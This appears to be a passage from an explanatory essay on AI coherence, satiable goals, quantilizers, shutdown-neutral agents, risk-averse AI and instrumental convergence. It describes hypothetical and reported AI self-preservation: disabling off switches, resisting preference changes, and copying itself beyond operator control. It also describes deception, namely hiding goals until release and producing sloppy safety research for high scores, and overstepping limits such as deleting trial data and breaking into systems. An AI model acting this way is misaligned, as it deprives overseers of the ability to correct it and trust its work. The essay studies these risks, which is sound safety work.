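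The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, and on software tasks where they took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this, because harder questions tend to need more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer group were more inconsistent.

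Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. But a small network may be biased only because it is bad at the task, so its bias is weak evidence about whether a powerful system would acquire the wrong goal.

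Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. If we average nine answers at a time from the model that is right 90% of the time, its variance falls from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal it wasn't trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals, which could make a capable model fail the same way every time.

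### Inconsistent errors are compatible with goals

*The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure "incoherence" in the conference abstract. Critics complained that the word suggested much more than the paper had measured, and Hägele and colleagues changed it to "error-incoherence". Their revised blog post also describes the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent.

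Error-incoherence needs its own name because it doesn't test the VNM axioms. The man who always drives further for cheap petrol and always pays to avoid a queue breaks the axioms in the same way each time, so his choices have no variance. He can therefore have lower error-incoherence than an agent with a single utility function whose choices vary because of random noise.

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error comes from variance, but it could still pursue goals contrary to ours. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

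Variation can also be part of pursuing a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night looks inconsistent if we record which window he chooses, but not if we record whether he is trying to get in.

The essay also criticizes the experiments for ignoring AI systems that hide their goals. Such a system would presumably do its best on an ordinary science test, and its few mistakes would not be evidence of its hidden goal. If it later pursued that goal consistently, this would count as bias only in a test that measured the outcome it was trying to bring about.

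The link between reasoning length and inconsistency is also hard to interpret. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but one critic points out that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The link would then reflect the question rather than the model. A model might also reason for longer on attempts where it is less certain.

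The best test of whether longer reasoning makes models incoherent is to change its length. When researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The models' errors were less consistent when they happened to reason for longer, but usually not when they were given a larger budget. This is evidence against longer reasoning itself being the cause of incoherence, and it fits the finding that reasoning makes stated preferences more consistent.

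### What success on long tasks shows

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

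Suppose an agent is equally likely to ruin a task in each minute of the time a person would need for it. A horizon of 3.5 minutes then means a chance of about 18% per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours means about 0.07%. Real tasks are less uniform, and agents can often recover from mistakes, but an agent that kept undoing its own work could hardly reach a 16-hour horizon.

This progress is compatible with the results on error-incoherence, because total error can fall while the share due to variance rises, as it does from the second row of the table to the third. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so we don't know how the errors of the newest agents divide between bias and variance.

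Success on long tasks is good evidence that an agent can organise many actions around one goal, but much weaker evidence that it has one utility function across tasks. A builder can spend a month installing a kitchen for one client and the next month removing an identical kitchen for another. We could say he always wants to do what his client asks, but this wouldn't tell us how he would choose if his instructions left something open, such as whether to spend more money to finish sooner.

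Researchers could give agents many long tasks in which they can choose whether to spend money to save time. If an agent would pay about £20 to save an hour whether it was repairing a database or planning a conference, a single utility function might describe its choices in both. If it would pay £5 in one task and £50 in the other, even though an hour mattered equally in both, its coherence would be limited to individual tasks, however long.

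## Can designers build agents with limited coherence, and would the limits last?

Designers may have some choice about what an agent wants and how far its consistency extends, because greater capability doesn't determine either. Researchers have proposed giving a system goals it can fully meet, or a utility function with a low ceiling. Other proposals would limit the system's consistency by capping how hard it searches for the best plan or by deliberately leaving gaps in its preferences.

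### Goals with a target

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, wants to model AI systems on homeostasis in animals. Such a system would have several objectives, each with its own target, and would lose points for overshooting a target as well as for falling short.

Suppose a household robot divides its time between c hours of cleaning and k hours of cooking. Its best plan depends on how the designer combines the two:

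| Score | Best use of 10 hours | Best use of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 2c + k | 10 cleaning | 100 cleaning |
| Concave: 2√c + √k | 8 cleaning, 2 cooking | 80 cleaning, 20 cooking |
| Set points: −(c − 6)² − (k − 2)² | 6 cleaning, 2 cooking, 2 idle | 6 cleaning, 2 cooking, 92 idle |

Under the weighted sum, an hour of cleaning always adds 2 and an hour of cooking always adds 1, so the robot never cooks. The square roots make the score concave, so each extra hour of a task adds less than the last. The robot then divides its time between the tasks, but it still uses every hour it can get. Only the robot with set points stops once it meets its targets. The squares also discourage it from neglecting one task for the other, because missing one target by four hours loses 16 points, while missing both by two hours loses only 8. A robot that maximises the expected value of any of these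 scores is VNM-coherent.

In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a reinforcement-learning agent in a small simulated world started short of two resources and learned to find more of both, but in 6,000 steps it only began to keep the first near its target.

In 2025 Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models respect targets stated in words. Their BioBlue benchmark put models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, through long text simulations in which they repeatedly chose how much of something to consume or produce. The models usually managed to keep one quantity near a target or avoid exhausting a renewable resource. When they had to balance two objectives, they often began well but later began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the other, and they seldom recovered once this started.

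Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models' errors weren't just confusion, because they resembled those of an agent with a single unlimited goal. But a language model's input includes its earlier moves, so the drift could also come from a tendency to repeat them. Researchers could test this by hiding those moves and showing the model only the current quantities. The models were also small, and newer systems have overtaken them. Still, the result shows that a model can interpret a target correctly and later fail to follow it.

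Some satiable goals may arise by accident. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should consider satisfying unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. The main example is a system that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and so produces sloppy safety research that looks good. If developers gave it high scores regardless of the quality of its work, it might concentrate on the research. This would work only if some score were high enough to satisfy the system. The essay still presents preventing unintended motives as the first line of defence.

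### A cap on optimisation

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the quantilizer in 2016 for cases where designers don't fully trust the utility function they wrote. It starts from a trusted distribution γ over plans, such as the plans that human workers would propose. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

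If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then Q(a) is either 0 or γ(a)/q, apart from a plan on the boundary, which gets something in between. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm that plan a causes, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing a plan from γ, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If human plans cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer's plans cause one at most once in 10,000. The rate reaches this limit if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%, in which case a maximiser might choose a disastrous plan every time.

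The inequality holds for every possible measure of harm, so the designers don't have to know what the disaster is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

Ortega and Braun's rule also starts from a default policy, but it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a plan can become. If a mistake gives one bad plan an enormous utility, their agent will almost certainly choose it. A quantilizer uses only the order of the plans, so with q = 0.01 the same mistake makes the plan at most 100 times as likely as under the default policy. Developers can get a similar guarantee by asking a language model for 100 answers and using the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if the model produces it, so its probability is at most 100 times what it would be in a single draw.

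The guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If human plans cause a disaster one time in 50, a limit of 100 times that rate exceeds 100% and gives no protection. Hard tasks also weaken the guarantee. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance of finding a cure, and expected harm could then be a million times higher than under γ.

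Long tasks raise a similar problem. If a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, an agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01 can make that sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them.

A quantilizer also violates the VNM axioms by design, since it may choose one plan in the top 1% over another that it ranks higher. Its designers will be tempted to reduce q, because each reduction raises the average score.

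### No preference about shutdown

Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would prefer making ten chairs by evening to making nine. It would have a preferential gap between any trajectory ending at noon and any ending in the evening.

Suppose a chair-making robot can disable its off switch, which takes long enough to make one chair.

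| Robot's choice | Runs until noon | Runs until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90% chance, 5 chairs | 10% chance, 10 chairs |
| Disables the switch | 10% chance, 4 chairs | 90% chance, 9 chairs |

A robot that maximises the expected number of chairs disables the switch, because this raises that number from 5.5 to 8.5. Thornley's robot compares only trajectories of the same length. Disabling the switch gives it four chairs instead of five if it stops at noon, and nine instead of ten if it stops in the evening, so it leaves the switch alone. For the same reason, it won't spend time getting someone to shut it down.

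This conclusion also assumes that an agent won't give up something it values just to change the odds of outcomes among which it has no preference. The proposal works only if resistance uses up something the agent values, because a robot that could disable the switch without effort would have no reason to leave it alone. Thornley expects resistance nearly always to use up some resources. Although the agent's preferences are incomplete, Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps would protect it from money pumps.

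In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button gave the agent more time. They ran each grid many times in a row and reduced the reward for run lengths the agent had already chosen often. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent always collects every available coin and that each earlier run of the same length multiplies its reward by 0.9. Ten long runs then earn about 6.5 in total, while five long and five short ones earn about 8.2. The agents had no memory of earlier runs, so their best policy was to choose the length at random.

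The reward also counted only the share of available coins that the agent collected, so a longer run didn't earn more just because it had more coins. The agents learned to divide their choices between the run lengths and to collect most of the available coins at each length. In 2026, Thornley and colleagues reported similar results for larger networks and a fine-tuned language model, including in situations they had not trained on.

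An agent's random choice between a short run and a long run is weak evidence of a preferential gap unless it continues when researchers add a coin to the long run. Dividing choices evenly on a grid is also very different from leaving an off switch alone when disabling it would help with a real task.

### A low ceiling on the value of resources

With the philosopher William MacAskill, Thornley also wrote Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which is about AI systems that have acquired goals their developers didn't intend. If a system wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the world, developers would have to offer it more than half the world's resources to stop it from trying. They could pay much less if it valued each extra dollar less than the last. The proposal is to train systems towards the utility function

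u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α determines how cautious it is. Its utility can never reach 1.

Let α be 0.01, and suppose the system has nothing. Rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing, so its expected utility is at most 0.5. If the system cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the x dollars they promised. It prefers to cooperate if

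0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought puts the necessary offer at $394, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. If the system were 90% sure of being paid, $82 would be enough.

Without the ceiling, some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile. But even with it, no payment is enough if the system assigns a successful rebellion at least as high a probability as payment. Forethought accepts this and hopes to use the method on less powerful systems, which could be paid to reveal their true goals and help with safety research.

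A system can also be too cautious. With α at 0.01, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but it would steal the $10 with α at 1.

The utility function is bounded above but not below. With α at 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so the system would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. If it were this risk-averse about human welfare, it might disobey any instruction that slightly increased the risk of a terrible outcome. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

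Several groups have trained language models to give answers that fit such utility functions. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that models could learn a range of chosen risk attitudes. The models had more difficulty with the exponential form when trained to imitate answers, and did much better when trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

Limits trained at low stakes may not hold when the stakes rise. Thornley and several colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices involving astronomical sums. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. This is a large change, but a safeguard against rebellion is not reliable if it fails in almost a third of cases.

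In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if they could read the description. The training questions were open-ended, and none asked the models to choose from a list of numerical gambles. Google's two Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as models that could read the description, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less.

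When the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Qwen models trained on the original format made it 46–57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better.

The larger Gemma model became too cautious. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should prefer the gamble to a certain $37. In close choices like this, the model refused the favourable gamble every time.

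All four models also became more inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later. This could make them harder to pay for work that people can't evaluate for years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $393 now is worth as much as about $633 in five years. At 50%, the later payment would have to be nearly $3,000, which is still affordable.

These choices were hypothetical, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Forethought suggests training systems with real payments that they can spend as they like, subject to safety checks.

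### Would an agent keep its own limits?

In 2011 the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent that accepts any good-enough plan may build a maximiser. Suppose an agent accepts any plan expected to produce at least 100 pens. It could make the pens itself or write a program that makes as many pens as possible. Both plans meet its standard, so it has no reason to reject the second.

A pen maximiser would overshoot a target of exactly 100 pens, but an agent with that target might still build a powerful machine to guard its pens. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely to build a maximiser as the people whose plans it samples. The preferential gap of Thornley's chair-making robot concerns only how long that robot itself runs. It might therefore build a second robot that resists being switched off, if this produced more chairs whether the first robot stopped at noon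 or in the evening.

A target doesn't remove the motive for endless checking either, as the agent that wanted only one paperclip showed. Designers could let an agent rest once it is at least 99% sure of meeting a target. But if it had 100 separate targets, each with an independent 0.9% chance of failure, it would rest despite a 60% chance of missing at least one. This tolerance also violates the VNM axioms, because the agent treats a 0.9% risk as if it were zero.

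Forethought argues that its exponential utility function is stable because an agent that maximises it satisfies all four axioms and so has no money pump to escape. Repeated gambles do not wear down its caution either. Suppose someone offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Many people would refuse to play once but would agree to play 100 times, because they would win $2,500 on average and have only about a 2% chance of losing money overall. For Forethought's agent, the change in wealth X from one gamble matters through

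E[e^(−0.01X)] = ½e^(−1.5) + ½e^(1) ≈ 1.47.

The agent refuses any gamble for which this number is more than 1. For 100 independent gambles, the number is 1.47¹⁰⁰, so the agent refuses them all. This removes one reason for the agent to change its attitude to risk, but it doesn't stop people from changing that attitude.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that one insatiable preference makes an agent's whole set of preferences insatiable. The traveller in the desert, who always wanted another dollar, is an example. A designer relying on satiable goals would therefore have to make every goal satiable, including any that the system acquired by accident during training.

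### Competition and cooperation

Even if each agent keeps its limits, agents without limits may come to control more of the world. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every year while the other stops at ten times its starting amount. After ten years, the first has 1,024 times its starting amount, about a hundred times as much as the second. Forethought counts it as an advantage that its cautious systems would avoid risky investments and so couldn't gradually buy control of the economy. But avoiding those investments would also make them fall behind less cautious rivals.

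The problem is smaller when a limited agent works for someone else. Hedge funds use bonuses to make cautious traders take risks with the fund's money, and Forethought expects the same method to work with AI systems. The owner would get bold investments from a system that remained cautious about its own wealth.

Supporters of homeostatic agents reply that limits also help an agent compete, because others can cooperate with it more easily. An agent that needs water may turn against someone who blocks its access to water, but others can predict this. An agent with an unlimited goal might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for a tiny gain. If others prefer to trade with predictable agents, the limited agent may do better.

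This advantage depends on partners being able to tell agents with limited goals from agents with unlimited ones. An agent with an unlimited goal could behave like a limited one until it had a rare opportunity to gain by betrayal. Predictability can also be a weakness, since an enemy who can fake a water shortage can control an agent that always responds to one. Maximisers can be fooled too, when their beliefs about the world are wrong. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest where partners can inspect how an agent works or have a long record of how it behaves when it could get away with betrayal.

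Caution may also hide a dangerous system for longer. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious systems would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning from earlier, failed attempts. The reply was that a system gives the same warning, without the damage, if it accepts payment to reveal its goals. Such offers work only if the system trusts them and would rather be paid than wait.

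### Can training instil the limits?

Training is a bigger obstacle than competition, because developers can't safely let a system practise with real chances to take over the world. In a discussion of *Risk-averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said it would be surprising if anything like current techniques produced risk aversion that held up in a superintelligent system. A respondent admitted being unsure about this but thought the method was likely enough to work to be worth trying, especially on less powerful systems.

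Risk aversion may be easier to instil than most goals, because developers can calculate the right answer to any gamble, whereas they may be unable to tell whether a system has followed their instructions in a million lines of code. They also wouldn't need to instil an exact level of risk aversion. Lowering α from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. The system's preferences could even be inconsistent, as long as it generally preferred a likely salary to a less likely takeover.

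A system that already had an ambitious goal and understood its training could give cautious answers until its developers released it. Forethought hopes to instil risk aversion before a system can do this, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. But if so few examples can create this disposition, later training may also remove it easily, so developers would have to test for it again after every round of training.

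## What follows for arguments that assume agents maximise expected utility?

Designers can't yet rely on training to limit a powerful system's goals, so it matters how dangerous a system without those limits would be. The best-known arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous describe machines that maximise expected utility. Some steps in these arguments assume VNM coherence, some assume a goal that the machine can never complete, and some assume neither.

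### Why most goals seem to need the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An advanced AI system has some goal for the future.
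2. Whatever the goal is, the system is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. The system will therefore probably try to stay switched on, protect its goal and acquire resources.

A system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible will calculate more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computers. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Each copy would still try to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies'.

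Omohundro introduces utility functions to resolve conflicts between goals. His example, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is a chess program that also plays checkers and must choose between them. A utility function would settle how much each game matters, but the program can have a reason to stay switched on without one, because even if it has a preferential gap between chess and checkers, it can't play either game when it is off.

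The claim about resources depends more on the goal. An agent calculating π can always use more computers because the calculation never ends. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a system that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the milk. This goal is harmless because it is urgent as well as satiable. The agent that wanted one paperclip by the end of the year also had a satiable goal, but it had time to guard its paperclip.

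A system may not try to get resources even if they would help it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligent system could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the cost would be low without knowing what the system wants.

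*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. An expected-utility maximiser with only one goal would therefore steal a second computer to make success even slightly more likely, just as the paperclip agent would hire more guards. A system that usually acts to further its goals but ignores tiny improvements would not. Assuming strict maximisation therefore matters most when the remaining gains are small.

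Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires agents to protect their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't neglecting any goal it has. Someone who is saving for a boat and loses interest in sailing isn't irrational if she spends the money on something else. But we can predict that an agent will protect its goals just from the fact that it cares now about what happens later. A father saving for his daughter's education would object today if someone proposed to hypnotise him into not caring about it, because he wants her to have the money.

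### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the claim about "most goals" precise. Rohin Shah, who came up with the twitching robot, co-wrote the paper. Leaving out two connecting passages, their main example gives an agent three options:

- It can switch off, and then it stays off for ever.
- It can go left to room L1, where it can stay. From L1 it can visit room L2, but it has to come straight back.
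- It can go right to rooms R1 and R2. It can stay in either one or move between them.

A reward function gives each of these states a number. The agent takes the route with the highest total reward, multiplying rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. R1 has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards. L1 has a power of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

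If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most goals favour going right. Whenever it prefers left, swapping the rewards of the left and right rooms makes it prefer right, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose R2 is worth 1, L1 is worth 0.7 and everything else is worth 0, so the agent goes right and gets 1 per step. After the swap, L2 is worth 1 and R1 is worth 0.7. The agent can be in L2 only half the time, so going left earns 0.5 per step. It still goes right because it can earn more there.

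The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If a patient agent can settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being off, and the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, being off is best for only one reward function in 1,000. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Under the game's usual rules, most possible reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the real score.

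These agents never make mistakes, so the theorem assumes full VNM coherence. It doesn't assume unbounded utility, because each environment has finitely many states, so every reward function has a highest value. The theorem's "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in this sense would take it from others.

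*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that make mistakes. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes. This includes any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. For example, suppose going left leads to outcome A and going right leads to B or C. An agent values one of the three at 1 and the others at 0, and chooses among them by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If it wants A, it goes left 58% of the time. If it wants B or C, it goes right 79% of the time. Two of the three goals therefore make it more likely to go right than left, even though it often fails to get the outcome it wants.

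An agent that switches between several rankings doesn't fit this description, but the result applies to each ranking while the agent is using it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function that developers trained them on. This condition matters because a system can rank outcomes consistently without optimising for them, as the language models did when they wrote no better to bring about outcomes they preferred.

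### Choosing desires at random

Gallow draws an agent's desires at random in a different way. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent called Sia, and represents how much she desires each possible world with a number. In his main model, he draws these numbers independently from the same bell curve. A world includes Sia's actions as well as their results, so she may dislike interrupting her work on π to take somebody's computers.

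If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone. If she has n options, the probability that she chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% for three options. But Gallow finds three biases in her choices.

Sia favours options that leave less to chance. The spread of an option's expected utility, over all the desires she might have, is proportional to

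√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the option leads to world W. An option that leads to one world for certain has a value of 1, while an even chance of two worlds has a value of about 0.71. The certain option's expected utility is more likely to be extreme, so with three or more options it is more often the best, and also more often the worst.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between a and b tomorrow, but changing her desires today would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she now prefers. The better of two random worlds beats a third random world two times in three, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

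Finally, the agent tends to keep her choices open. Suppose someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and she can take only one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the one she wants most, so she usually waits.

The option that keeps more choices open can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines that Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, her desires are more likely to favour it than the safe option in the first round. Gallow concludes that his three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

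Sia maximises expected utility perfectly, so this weakness in Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on limits to coherence. Even a fully coherent agent is dangerous only if it has certain desires and faces certain choices. But random desires are a poor model of the desires a system gets from training. Many desires Sia might have, such as a wish to twitch, are so strange that nobody would train a system to have them. A company that trains a system to win contracts gives it a goal that money and influence would plainly help it achieve.

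### What the coherence argument can still deliver

Bales divides the coherence argument into three claims: agents that violate the axioms are open to exploitation, advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three but thinks weaker versions are useful.

The first claim fails for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of some disaster, and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

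Against the second, Bales argues that satisfying the axioms protects a system less than it seems to. A system with consistent preferences could still lose its money to fraud or force, so developers might do better to teach a system about fraud. Becoming consistent can also conflict with the system's own preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor with the last preference reversed. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which makes things worse by the first system's standards.

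The third claim fails because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales suggests restricting the utility functions we consider, for example to simple ones or those that current training methods are likely to produce. But this requires knowledge about AI systems that the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

The remaining claim is that development will push advanced systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations they often meet and where others could actually exploit them. The approximation need not be close. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models, including game theory and informal ideas about goals, and suggests that a system's goals may matter more than whether its choices fit the formal theory.

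### Steering without the theorems

One argument from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on money pumps. It appears in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces parts of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving hard problems means finding plans nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles, and that a system that thinks this way will also get round safeguards that stand between it and its goal. They therefore expect that making a system more intelligent will tend to make it less corrigible.

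These arguments also draw on simple mathematical models. Suppose a button is meant to switch a system from utility function U₁, which rewards following instructions, to U₂, which rewards shutting down cleanly. While it maximises U₁, the system has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. Designers could instead give it a single function that equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. But if the system expects a utility of 0.6 from following instructions and 0.9 from shutting down, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing the button. Designers could rescale the functions so that the system expects 0.6 from either outcome. If a setback then lowers the expected utility of following instructions to 0.4, the system again has a reason to get the button pressed. MIRI held workshops on the problem, but nobody found a good solution.

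The button models assume complete preferences, so they don't cover Thornley's agents, which have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. The argument about obstacles assumes only that a system keeps choosing actions that lead towards the same result. This requires something close to coherence, because a system that dams a river on Monday and opens the dam on Tuesday isn't working towards one result. But the system only has to be consistent about the river, so it could have circular preferences about music and still build the dam.

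Controlling the whole future would involve many projects that draw on the same resources. A system that made inconsistent trade-offs between those projects would waste some of its resources, just as a hospital that makes inconsistent trade-offs can save fewer lives than its resources allow. The system might still have far more resources than anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. Nobody has shown that such models have one stable utility function, so if the model really was protecting its preferences, it may have done so without one. It may instead have been imitating what people write about AI.

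### A risk argument that doesn't need the axioms

We can restate the danger without assuming that an AI system has a utility function at all:

1. Developers build systems that can carry out long projects in the real world.
2. At least one of these systems has a lasting goal that people don't want it to pursue.
3. In its situation, gaining power or avoiding correction would serve this goal at a cost the system accepts.
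4. The system is capable enough to succeed, or to do serious harm by trying.

According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, which includes long projects. Suppose such a system runs a company's drug trials for five years and develops the goal of getting a particular drug to market. It deletes unfavourable results and copies itself to a server its operators don't control, so that nobody can replace it before regulators approve the drug. These actions endanger patients even if the system has circular preferences among hospitals and a preferential gap between two other drugs, and even though its goal is satiable and its utility has a ceiling.

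This argument is narrower than the coherence argument, which was meant to apply to every sufficiently advanced system. Whether it applies to a given system depends on which goals training produced, what the system would lose or risk by seeking power, and how closely people are watching. These questions are hard, but researchers can study them in real systems, whereas they cannot find out by experiment what share of all possible goals favours taking power.

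### Does inconsistency make an agent safe?

If an agent can be dangerous without being coherent, a system's incoherence is weak evidence that it is safe. People violate the independence axiom and still run armies and drug cartels. Bales points out that a company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences. Suppose two of three directors prefer factory site X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No utility function over the sites fits the board's preferences. Yet all three directors may vote to borrow the money for a factory and to let it pollute the river.

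The directors agree about means despite disagreeing about ends, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect this. Successive governments of a democracy may reverse each other's policies but still keep the army and the tax office. Similarly, an AI system that alternates between several rankings of outcomes could consistently try to stay switched on, if that helped with all of them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Such break-ins require skill at a particular task but no settled preferences about anything else.

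A system's inconsistency may at least make its faults easier to notice. Jakub reports Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence in AI models would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent model with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until those goals conflicted with ours. Jakub is sceptical, partly because a very clever coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a system randomly does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Over a million tasks, the system would do about 100 harmful things.

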